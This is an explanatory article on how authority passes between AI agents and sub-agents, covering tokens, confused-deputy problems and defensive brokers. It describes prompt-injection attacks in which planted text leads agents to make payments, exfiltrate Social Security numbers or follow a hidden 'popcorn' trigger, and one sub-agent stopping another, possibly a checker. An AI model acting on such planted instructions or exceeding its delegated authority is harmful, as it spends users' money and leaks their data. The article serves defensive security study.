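# Delegated authority between AI agents: how it passes to sub-agents, how it is traced, limited and withdrawn

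## How one agent comes to act with another's authority

Delegated authority between AI agents is permission to act that one agent passes to another along with part of a task. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and carries out the steps the model picks. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes this loop. The agent gives the model a context containing the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and earlier results. The model's output selects a tool, such as a mail service or a payment system. The agent calls the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the process until either the model or the agent's own code ends the task.

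A tool in this loop can be another agent, with its own model and tools. That agent needs access to be useful, and its access often comes from the calling agent's own. After two or three such steps, there are other agents between the person who asked for a money transfer and the program that makes it. Many of the ideas for managing this kind of delegation are forty or fifty years old, because programs were already acting for people on the shared computers of the 1970s.

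### Alice's invoices

Suppose Alice asks an agent, O, to settle the March invoices. O is an orchestrator, which means it splits a task into parts and gives them to other agents. It creates a retriever, R, to fetch the invoices from the mail, and a payer, P, to pay them. R and P both call the same checking agent, C, which calls D, an agent at another company.

| Agent | Works for | What it may do |
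|---|---|---|
| O, orchestrator | Alice | Read the "invoices" mail folder, read the ledger, pay suppliers up to $5,000 in total, all until 18:00 |
| R, retriever | O | Read the "invoices" mail folder |
| P, payer | O | Pay listed suppliers, at most $500 per payment, for 30 minutes |
| C, checking agent | R and P | Nobody has specified |
| D, agent at another company | C | Nobody has specified |

Alice never mentioned C or D and may not know they exist. O did not share the ledger, so neither R nor P can read it.

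Everyone in the table is a principal, and so is Alice. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial, uses the word for whatever receives authorizations in a computer system, which also makes the principal the unit of accountability. For agents, the word is best read broadly, as any person, organisation or program whose authority someone can represent, limit and record, so Alice's employer is a principal too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, places an operator between the user and the orchestrator. The operator is the organisation that configures the agent, supplies its credentials and sets policy. For example, Alice might ask for a payment that her employer's rules forbid.

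The permission that Alice gives O is the root grant, from which all later authority in the task derives. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a grant must contain for a machine to enforce it: who holds it, its purpose, which kinds of data the holder may carry, which operations the holder may perform, where the data may go, and how many more times the holder may pass authority on. The prototype leaves out an expiry time, so Alice's 18:00 expiry would need its own field.

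O is the parent agent of R and P, which are its sub-agents. The record of which agent passed authority to which is called a delegation chain if each agent has only one parent. Here C has two parents, so the record is a delegation graph.

### Names, proofs and permissions

Identity, authentication and authorization are easily confused. P's identity is the name by which other systems know it. Authentication checks that the program calling the payment service is P. Authorization is the decision whether P may pay this supplier $400 at this moment. Kasselman and colleagues treat these as layers, with a credential (a key, certificate or token) between identity and authentication, because an agent must be able to prove that a name is its own. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has since adopted their draft. A successful login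 does not by itself give an agent permission to act, because it can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

Much delegation on the web uses OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program get limited access to a person's data at another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) outlines the exchange. O asks Alice for access. Once she approves, O sends proof of the approval to an authorization server, which issues an access token representing the scope and duration of the access she approved. O then presents the token to the payment service, which validates it and serves the request, so O never needs Alice's password.

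The tokens Jones and Hardt describe are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, without any further proof. If O copies its token to P, the payment service receives the same token from either. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) model common practice in agent frameworks as unrestricted copying of this kind.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another at an authorization server, distinguishes two ways P can act on Alice's behalf. Under impersonation, the payment service cannot tell P from Alice, so Alice appears to be paying. Under delegation, P keeps its own identity, and the token can name both P and Alice, whose rights P is using. Impersonation does not necessarily give P more power. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be limited in scope and time, or even work only once.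 Even then, P could leave a trail with only Alice's name on it.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler named FORT in the directory SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about use of the programming language in the file (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. One day a user entered (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

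Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could block output outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to want output elsewhere. It could block all output to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could block (SYSX)BILL by name, but then somebody would have to amend the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

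He argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its directory, and could not indicate which one to use. The user had no right to overwrite the bills, but the compiler did, so the user could overwrite them by giving the compiler the file's name. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, which worked until some applications needed more than two.

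Hardy preferred to solve the problem with capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. A capability both identifies the file and permits writing to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user without one for the billing file could not have the compiler write to it. Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, so his view that they must be the foundation of any system is partly a vendor's view, but his diagnosis of the problem doesn't depend on it.

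An AI agent can end up in the compiler's position whenever it reads something a stranger wrote. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, in the hope that the agent will follow them. Suppose a message in Alice's "invoices" folder contains a line asking for an extra $450 to be paid to a listed supplier. R reads the message and reports an invoice, O passes it along, and P pays. The sender never had authority over Alice's money, but P did. Surapani and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a user asks only for a summary of invoices and the orchestrator fails to pass on that the task is read-only.

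They also list three differences from Hardy's case. A model chooses its actions probabilistically, based on whatever text it is given. Authority is spread across people, operators and several agents. And the hostile request is part of a document, whereas Hardy's user had to type a file name where the compiler expected one. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could in principle have specified which authority each should use. A language model, by contrast, receives Alice's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text.

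For this reason capabilities help P less than they would have helped the compiler. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, because untrusted content has no way to borrow unrelated authority. But P's job is to pay listed suppliers, so the authority involved here is related, and a capability for exactly that job still lets P send the $450.

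Agents can also confuse one another. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this depends on the receiving agent treating an upstream request as authorized, and language models are prone to it because their developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it and delegates the forbidden step to that agent.

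### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, more as warnings than as absolute rules. Two of them recur throughout the work on agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

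Hardy's compiler broke this rule because it had access to a whole directory when it needed only one file. A licence for (SYSX)STAT alone would have protected the billing file. It would not have ended the confusion, because a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and overwritten the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection. Similarly, the $500 cap and the supplier list limit what a stranger's message can make P do, but some misuse remains possible.

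Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Both points matter more for agents than they did for mainframes. If the payment service checks P's authority once and then accepts whatever P sends for the next half hour, any change Alice makes to that authority will have no effect until the half hour is over.

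An agent's limits should be checked outside its model, because a defence that relies on the model to recognise every trick will fail when it misses one. A component outside the model that permits or denies an action is called an enforcement point. A payment service that rejects any payment over $500 is an enforcement point, but a line in P's instructions forbidding such payments is not, because the model may not follow it. Dantuluri and Sundi propose a demanding test, which is to assume that an attacker controls all of the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority that somebody explicitly delegated to it. They work for a company that sells this kind of control, but the test is sensible.

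### Passing authority on

It is not dangerous in itself for authority to pass from Alice to O to P. Alice wants it to, because otherwise the invoices would go unpaid. There is even a case for more hand-overs. R reads mail from strangers but cannot pay anyone, while P can pay but has no access to the mail. This looks somewhat safer than giving one agent both powers, although what R reports still reaches P. Surapani and colleagues accept that authority can pass between agents without harm. They see the problem in hand-overs that do not explicitly narrow it, as when a sub-agent whose job is to summarise inherits permission to write.

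Tran-Truong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator gives the formatting to a worker agent, but the contract contains a planted instruction to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The workflow leaks if the worker can reach that address. Authority grows if the worker can create a helper with wider access than its own. If the worker's token still works after the user cancels the task, the worker can keep acting with authority that should have ended. They identify the root cause as "delegation without attenuation", where attenuation means making a child's authority a subset of its parent's. This understates the role of the planted instruction, without which nobody would have tried to send the covenants anywhere. But attenuation is the right place to look for a remedy, since a limit on where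 the worker can send data holds even if the worker follows the planted instruction.

Records are needed even when every agent stays within its limits. If P stays within $500 but every payment appears under Alice's name, no one can later establish whether Alice, O or P chose to make a given payment. Without a record of the hand-overs, it is also hard to list who can do what. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user named O'Hara can get at a certain file. Looking up O'Hara's permissions is not enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the permissions on the file, or change who may change them, and so on up. With agents, the search must also include everyone who could pass D a permission that D does not now hold.

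### Three questions about D

Suppose that at 17:20 D asks the ledger service at Alice's company for one supplier's payment history.

*Who authorised it?* D was answering C, and C was answering either R or P. If the ledger service receives a token naming only Alice or only C, the request doesn't show which branch of the task it belongs to, or whether it belongs to Alice's task at all.

The request to read the ledger was outside the limits and should be refused, because no path from Alice to D carries that permission. O did not pass it to R or P, and C and D work only for those two. Alice's root grant does cover reading the ledger, so a check against that grant alone would wrongly let the request through.

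*Can it be stopped?* Suppose Alice had cancelled the whole task at 17:10. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls agents that keep running after their supervisor has gone "orphaned instances", and adds that a withdrawal in mid-task has to interrupt the agents, which a check at the start of the task cannot do. If D's token came from a token exchange, cancelling the original token might not cancel D's. In the token exchange standard, Jones and colleagues state that an exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens, and they leave it to each deployment whether a revocation carries over. Alice's company cannot switch off D, which runs on somebody else's machines, but the company's ledger service can stop answering D's requests. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that letting a user finish may be unacceptable to an owner who has just realised that a file is sensitive,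 but that cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work. Alice would face the same choice if P were halfway through a batch of payments.

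## What a sub-agent receives when nothing limits it

The easiest way for O to equip R and P is to give each a copy of its own token. In the "default runtime" that Dantuluri and Sundi use as their baseline, every sub-agent and tool receives a copy of the parent's single broad token, and the agent's own model decides which actions to allow.

In the invoice example, Alice approves access once and the authorization server issues O a single token. Suppose this token has the same limits as her root grant, so it opens the "invoices" folder and the ledger and permits payments of up to $5,000 in total until 18:00. O copies it to R and P, they pass it to C, and C sends it to D at the other company. Every service accepts the token from any of these agents. The tighter limits in the table, such as P's $500 cap, now exist only in the agents' instructions, which no service receives.

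R can therefore do anything O can. If a message in the folder asks for a $5,000 payment, R can make it without going through O or P, so the agent that reads strangers' mail is no longer separate from the agent that pays. D's request at 17:20 also succeeds, because the token covers the ledger.

Many real tokens grant broader access than Alice's. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Programs called "servers" offer these tools to agents. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that current MCP servers typically give a caller either full access or none. For example, the official server for Snowflake, a database service, accepts any query an agent writes.

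The payment service's log would show the amount and time of each payment, all made with one token issued for Alice, but not which agent sent each request. The same happens with service accounts, which belong to a program. An O'Reilly article points out that if three agents share one service account, all their actions look the same in the logs. The article's author is developing a token format meant to fix this, but the point follows from how shared credentials work.

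Suppose Alice's company learns at 17:10 that R is following a stranger's instructions. The authorization server can revoke the token, but that stops O, P, C and D as well as R, because they all hold the same one. To finish the invoices, Alice has to approve a new token and O has to give it to P, C and D. Shutting down R's program instead would be less disruptive, but the token would still work for anyone R had sent it to. The problem grows with the number of holders. Some organisations give all their employees the same key for an MCP server, and replacing it means changing every employee's configuration, which *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes as infeasible for large teams.

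### Four attacks and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi ran four attacks against their default runtime, and all four succeeded:

- **Confused deputy.** An agent misuses authority it legitimately holds, as when P pays the stranger's $450.
- **Token theft.** The attacker copies a token from an agent or tool and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation.** Injected text makes an agent acquire or use permissions its task does not need, as when R makes a payment.
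- **Compromised sub-agent.** The attacker controls an agent such as C, whose token reaches far beyond the checking of invoices.

They use these to derive eight requirements for a system that would resist a hijacked model. The table's right-hand column gives their verdict on MCP's authorization rules.

| Requirement | In the invoice example | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a human grant | C's token shows the path back to Alice | Partial |
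| Attenuation at every hand-over | R's token cannot permit payments | Absent |
| Holder binding | A stolen copy of P's token is useless elsewhere | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | P's token expires after 30 minutes | Provided |
| Automatic replacement of keys | The key that proves P's identity changes regularly | Partial |
| Prompt revocation | Services soon refuse R once Alice cancels it | Partial |
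| Complete, tamper-evident log | Each payment's record names Alice, O and P | Absent |
| Enforcement outside the model | The payment service refuses a $600 payment, whatever P's model decides | Partial |

They regard the last requirement as the crucial one. They also compared nine existing standards and token formats with the list and found that none covers all of it.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used libraries for building agents, provide none of the eight by default, and Dantuluri and Sundi rate all three as vulnerable to all four attacks. The evidence is strongest for LangGraph (version 1.2.10), because they ran it. They built a real workflow and replaced the model with a script to test only the authorization, and tool calls outside the task went through. For CrewAI (1.15.13) and AutoGen (0.7.5), they inspected the code that executes tools and found no check there. For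 MCP, they read the July 2026 version of the specification and rate it as vulnerable to three of the attacks. They rate it as partly protected against token theft because each token names the server it is for, so a token for the mail server would not work at the payment server.

Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three libraries claims to be an authorization system. They found that the libraries leave authorization to developers, which is a weaker claim than that the libraries contain bugs. A separate 2026 audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi summarise, found a similar gap in LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, none of them rechecks each call the model makes against the values in it, such as the amount of a payment.

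The ratings of MCP are less reliable because Dantuluri and Sundi contradict themselves. In their second table, on what each standard can satisfy, they rate MCP as lacking key replacement and revocation and as partly providing a log, the reverse of their ratings in the first table. They invite readers to question individual ratings. They don't credit MCP with attenuation in either table, and that gap matters most when one agent hands work to another.

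### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines of Python through which every tool call must pass. Each agent first proves its identity to the broker. When O hands work to R, the broker issues R a new, short-lived token that covers only R's task and works only for R. At each tool call, the broker checks the token's signature, whether the token has been revoked, whether it belongs to the caller, and whether the action meets its conditions. No model takes part in the decision. An agent cannot remove a condition from its token, because the signature depends on a secret that only the broker holds. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it. The broker logs the delegation chain.

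The broker blocked all four attacks. The confused deputy attack it blocked must have been misuse outside the delegated task, because the broker, like a capability, would still let P pay the stranger's $450.

Next they attacked the broker itself in 11 ways, all of which failed. They forged tokens, both from scratch and with a guessed secret. They removed, widened and garbled a token's conditions. They replayed a stolen token and tried to rebind one to a different agent. They asked for wider authority during a hand-over, and tried to pass on a token that the agent did not hold. They also used an expired token and the child of a revoked one. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens they tried, which mainly rules out coding mistakes, because a random guess has practically no chance against a signature of this kind. In a further test, an attacker who could present the victim's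 identity was able to use the victim's token, as they had expected.

One test measured how much a compromised sub-agent can reach. It used a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a pairing of a tool and a resource, and 2,000 random delegation scenarios. With a copied bearer token, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average.

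Both numbers follow from the design. The copied token opened everything because Dantuluri and Sundi had given it access to everything, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they handed out. They put less weight on the size of the reduction than on the fact that reach under the broker depends on the task and stays the same however many tools a company adds. That advantage requires somebody to describe each task narrowly. If O requested a token for the whole mailbox because it had not identified the folder R would need, the broker would issue it, provided O had that access itself. The broker also works with simple pairs of tools and resources, so in practice someone would have to translate real tool calls into such pairs correctly.

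A decision takes about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token takes about 5.4. A broker on another machine would take longer, but a model call usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so the added delay would hardly matter. Dantuluri and Sundi expect the main burden to be running the broker and the identity system behind it.

The researchers have not yet connected the broker to any of the libraries or tried it with a live model. They also have not released its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The results do not carry over to the similar product that their company, VotalAI, sells, because that product relies on customers' own identity providers for holder binding, key replacement and revocation. The study is good evidence that the checks are simple and add little overhead, but much weaker evidence of how much harm they would prevent in a real company.

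### What coding agents pass on

Coding agents offer a way to check this account because their makers document what sub-agents inherit. Most supported sub-agents by March 2026, according to Willison (2026). In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a sub-agent starts with much the same powers as its parent unless someone restricts it.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a Claude Code sub-agent whose definition lists no tools inherits nearly all of its parent's tools. The few exceptions include the tool for asking the user a question. Most sub-agents run in the background by default, and those that do lose some more built-in tools but keep every MCP tool. MCP tools are often the ones that reach outside accounts. A sub-agent that uses one of the session's existing MCP servers also shares its parent's connection. If O and R reached the mail this way, they would share a login,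 so the mail server could not use it to tell them apart or to cut off only R.

Claude Code also has permission modes, which determine what an agent may do without asking the user. If the parent is in one of the more permissive modes, the sub-agent runs in that mode too, even if its definition sets a stricter one. A sub-agent can skip permission prompts altogether only if its parent does. However, its definition can give it MCP servers that the parent doesn't have. A person normally writes that definition, so this may be deliberate, but it means that a sub-agent's tools are not always a subset of its parent's. For example, a parent without a payment tool could ask a sub-agent that has one to make a payment.

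Developers can restrict a sub-agent by listing the tools it may use or the tools it may not. Any tool excluded either way is missing from the sub-agent's session, according to Anthropic's guide for developers. They can also attach a "hook", a script that runs before each tool call and can block it. Anthropic's example is a script that lets a sub-agent read a database but blocks commands that would change it. Both methods work outside the model, so they still apply if the sub-agent is hijacked.

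Limits set in a sub-agent's definition can fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code ignores any field name it does not recognise and reports no error in the session, so if a developer misspells the field that lists forbidden tools, the sub-agent can still use them. If the definition comes from a project folder the user has not yet marked as trusted, Claude Code skips the sub-agent's hooks but still runs it.

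According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of June 2026, Codex sub-agents also inherit the parent's sandbox policy, which governs access to files and the network. Codex reapplies any change the user has made during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file has different defaults. This includes the `--yolo` flag, which gives full access. A developer can mark a sub-agent as read-only, but a parent running with `--yolo` appears to override this.

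### Keys within reach of a shell

An agent that can run shell commands may have more authority than is apparent from its list of tools. Developers often store keys in environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a program passes to the programs it starts. A sub-agent with no payment tool could look for a payment key in these variables and call the payment service itself. Anthropic describes an example research sub-agent, which has three reading tools and the shell, as unable to edit or write files, but shell commands can write files if the permission rules allow it.

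By default, Codex passes every environment variable to the commands it runs, except those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, as OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows. Because the filter checks only names, a database password in a variable called DATABASE_URL would get through. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* suggests starting instead from an empty or minimal set and adding what a task needs, to avoid leaking secrets.

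According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code adds the variables in its settings file to its own environment, which its commands inherit. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, an independent guide, warns that by default, commands in the optional sandbox still receive the full environment, including tokens. Anthropic said in May 2026 that these commands can read almost any file on the computer but write only inside the working folder. The same limits apply to any programs the commands start, but the limits are no tighter for a sub-agent's commands than for its parent's. A newer setting blocks access to chosen credential files and removes sensitive variables before each command runs. Arrange Act Assert, a programming site, recommends starting with it.

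What an agent inherits can depend even on the programming language. Anthropic's developer toolkit lets users specify environment variables for the agent. The TypeScript version replaces the existing environment with these variables, while the Python version adds them to it. A Python developer who lists two harmless variables may therefore still pass on every access key in the existing environment.

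MCP servers raise the same problem when they run on the user's computer. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that these servers often have all the user's privileges, so a hijacked agent may be able to reach any credential that the user can.

All of this can be avoided. When Claude Code runs on the web, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials for git, the program that manages versions of code, out of the agent's sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code*, a separate proxy holds the real token, and the agent gets only a limited credential for the proxy. Before passing a request to GitHub, the proxy checks, for example, that the agent is changing only the branch set for the task. A sub-agent inside that sandbox cannot copy the real token because it has no access to it.

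### Open servers and shared keys

The independent measurements so far cover the servers that agents connect to. They measure how often a service could tell one caller from another, but not how often a parent agent copies its key to a sub-agent.

The largest of these studies, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined 7,973 live servers. About 41% required no credentials, another 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth. On one of the open servers, anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names and addresses. Dantuluri and Sundi report that Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

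*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers and found that 380, or 92%, had no OAuth. Most of the 414 were open or used fixed bearer tokens, some of which were predictable or empty. The rates of OAuth use in the two studies, 8% and 30%, probably differ because the studies chose their servers differently, so neither figure is safe to apply to MCP as a whole. In both studies, many servers had no standard way to give R less access than O, or to withdraw R's access alone.

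Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found functions for using the network in 1,438 and for using system resources in 1,237. The scan shows what the code could do, which may be more than it does in practice. *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools for running commands on the server's machine that required no login, so an agent that can reach one doesn't need an inherited credential to use it.

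## Authority and secrets carried in the context

Suppose Alice's company fixes all of this, so that R and P each hold a token with only the limits in the table and can't reach any spare keys. O still has to tell them what to do, so it writes each of them a prompt. It may also add a summary or full copy of the conversation, some files, or access to a memory that all the agents share. Any of these can change what R and P know or do, even when O passes them no new token.

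Passing context between agents can go wrong in four ways. First, the context may include a secret. If Alice typed the password for a supplier's website into the conversation and O gives P the whole conversation, P can log in to that website, however narrow its own token is. Second, the context may include private data that the task doesn't require, as when O forwards an email thread so that C can check an invoice number, and the thread also mentions an employee's illness. Third, an agent may mistake a stranger's instruction for the user's, as P does when it pays the extra $450. Fourth, an agent may fail to pass on a restriction. For example, Alice asks O to check with her before paying any supplier for the first time, but O tells P only to "pay the March invoices".

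### From a summary to a payment

The read-only invoice task from Surapani and colleagues, mentioned earlier, combines a planted instruction with a lost restriction. It is a six-step illustration, not an experiment.

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message containing text from an untrusted source.
3. The text asks for something more, such as a payment.
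4. The orchestrator passes this to a finance sub-agent and leaves out that the task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can tell which program called it, but not that a stranger's text was the reason.

The finance sub-agent could make payments, presumably because that is its normal job. Only the user's request made this task read-only, and that limit existed only in the orchestrator's context. A read-only token would have stopped the payment at step 5, whatever the orchestrator left out. Such a token would not help Alice, because she wants P to pay people.

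Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the delegation graph separate from an information graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. In Alice's case, the delegation graph runs from Alice to O to P. Nothing in it is wrong, and the stranger does not appear in it. The information graph has a path from the stranger through the mail service, R and O to P. The mail service belongs in both graphs because R needs permission to read it and because it delivers text from people who have no permissions.

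A decision about a payment should use both the delegation graph, which shows whether P has the authority, and the information graph, which shows whether the content behind the request is allowed to trigger the use of that authority. The payment service normally has evidence only of P's authority. Whether the content was allowed to trigger the payment is hard to establish even inside O, because nobody can reliably tell which sentence in O's context led to it.

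### What a child remembers

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models agents that create other agents as a tree with a main agent at the top. Each new sub-agent gets a role, a lifespan, a set of powers such as creating or stopping other agents, and either all of its parent's memory, a part that the parent selects, or none. Every sub-agent has exactly one parent, so the model doesn't cover agents like C, which works for both R and P.

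They then state three invariants, which are rules that a secure system must never break. For a parent *a* and a child *b*:

- **Memory isolation:** *b*'s memory stays within what its mode allows, which is *m(a)*, the parent's whole memory, or *σ(a, b)*, the part that *a* selected for *b*, or nothing.
- **Resource access:** *Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))*, meaning that *b* can use only the tools that its role *ρ(b)* calls for.
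- **Termination scope:** an agent may stop only its own children, except that the main agent may stop any agent.

A system that deliberately copies everything from a parent agent to its sub-agent still satisfies the memory rule, so the rule does not protect the sub-agent if the parent has already read hostile content.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated violations in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, with command-line tools switched on. In one test, they told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When they used the word with the sub-agent, it read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule directly. If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, an instruction planted in the main agent reaches all its descendants. The sub-agent could follow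 the rule because OpenClaw by default gives sub-agents every tool except those for managing sessions.

Copying causes a different problem when the parent's memory changes later, because a child works from a snapshot of that memory taken when the child was created. If Alice then corrects O, or someone deletes a planted instruction from O's memory, R and P keep the old version. Cai and colleagues derive this problem from the design, but the one they demonstrated is a related problem in which the main agent checked a shared file and recorded that it was safe, a sub-agent changed the file, and the record stayed the same.

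The researchers also had the main agent create two sub-agents to follow the price of Bitcoin. They then told one sub-agent to stop the other, and it did, although it was not the other's parent. A person typed that instruction, but an inherited instruction could have the same effect. Stopping an agent this way would matter most if its job was to check the other agents' work.

The violations also occurred with models from five other companies, which supports the researchers' view that the framework is at fault. However, the researchers give demonstrations without success rates, so it's unclear how often the violations would happen.

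Two other frameworks that Cai and colleagues examined, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role, so it inherits only what the parent puts in that prompt. Neither has the kind of long-running sub-agent that stopped its sibling in OpenClaw. Both still leave sub-agents with outdated information. The researchers attribute the improvement to fewer features rather than deliberate security, so it could disappear as the frameworks add more.

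### How much agents tell each other

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures oversharing between agents. It opens with a scheduling agent that sent a user a clean appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

The study used 1,000 tasks written for it, covering healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private fields and needed three of them. Five models from 2024 each did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker, giving 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The study counted a leak in a given place if a field the task did not need appeared there.

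| Where the field turned up | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work made leaks less common in final answers but more common across the whole system. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final answer was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. That figure is a share of all runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss. Among runs with a leak, such a check would miss about 60%.

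The researchers say they mainly measure breaches of data minimisation, the principle of sharing only what a task needs. The leaks are not break-ins, and both agents may belong to the same organisation. The 68.8% figure is not a general rate for agents. In smaller tests of four frameworks without attacks, messages leaked data in 28% to 35% of runs. The researchers attribute the gap to the attacks in the main test, but their own breakdown contradicts this, since messages leaked data in 69.3% of that test's runs without an attack and 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks.

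In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) took 485 of these tasks and added more agents, none of which had permission to see the private data. Without any attack, the data reached at least one added agent in 35% of runs with one coordinator and six workers, and in 50% of runs with a seven-agent hierarchy. Across the larger layouts, the rate was 57–66% for GPT-5-mini but 9–12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

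Leakage also varied by framework. In a comparison of eight frameworks running the same model, it ranged from 43% in AutoGen to 0.3% in Google's Agent Development Kit. But AutoGen did better than LangGraph at keeping data from travelling further. When the data had to pass through an intermediate agent in the seven-agent hierarchy, it reached an added agent in 2.8% of AutoGen runs and 60.3% of LangGraph runs. AutoGen's agents send messages, so each has to repeat the data for it to go further, while LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this a plausible explanation but not a proven one. If it is right, restrictions such as "read-only" can also be lost when agents don't repeat them.

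### Getting the data out

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could exploit this kind of trust when access control was working. In the test, an orchestrator directed a database agent and an agent that sent email. The database agent could read a private table of employees' Social Security numbers only when a privileged user made the request. The attacker lacked that privilege but could place text in a public table.

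The attack worked when a privileged user asked a harmless question and the database agent came across the planted text. The agent fetched the private numbers and told the orchestrator to send them to an outside address, and the email agent sent them. Each agent used only permissions it already had.

The researchers ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, testing every combination of 20 versions of the planted text, five questions and three database sizes ten times. A trial counted as a success only if the right data reached the right address. GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once every 4 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56, depending on the database and on whether the attacker knew its structure. o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Newer models may resist these texts better, but attackers can write new ones.

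Claude Sonnet 4 was much less safe as the orchestrator when GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents. The attack then succeeded about once every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had reworded the planted instruction, which removed the evidence that an outsider was behind it, and the orchestrator no longer detected anything suspicious. A careful orchestrator is therefore not much protection if less careful agents read the data for it.

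### Permitted answers that add up

C receives the invoices from R and the payment dates from P, and needs both for its checks. Together they show that Alice's company has started paying its suppliers late, which nobody meant to tell C or D. This is aggregation, in which several permitted reads together reveal something that nobody permitted. Checking each tool call separately cannot catch it. Surapani and colleagues compare it to an old database problem, where a series of harmless statistical queries can expose one person's record.

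*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) uses 119 scenarios to test whether an attacker can combine answers from several agents to infer something sensitive. Some scenarios lead to a sensitive conclusion and others to a harmless one. In one example, one agent knows customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. An attacker who asks all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart. When the agents simply reasoned step by step before answering, two of the three models tested refused only 31–39% of the sensitive queries. These results are close to a worst case because the attacker was given a correct plan of what to ask.

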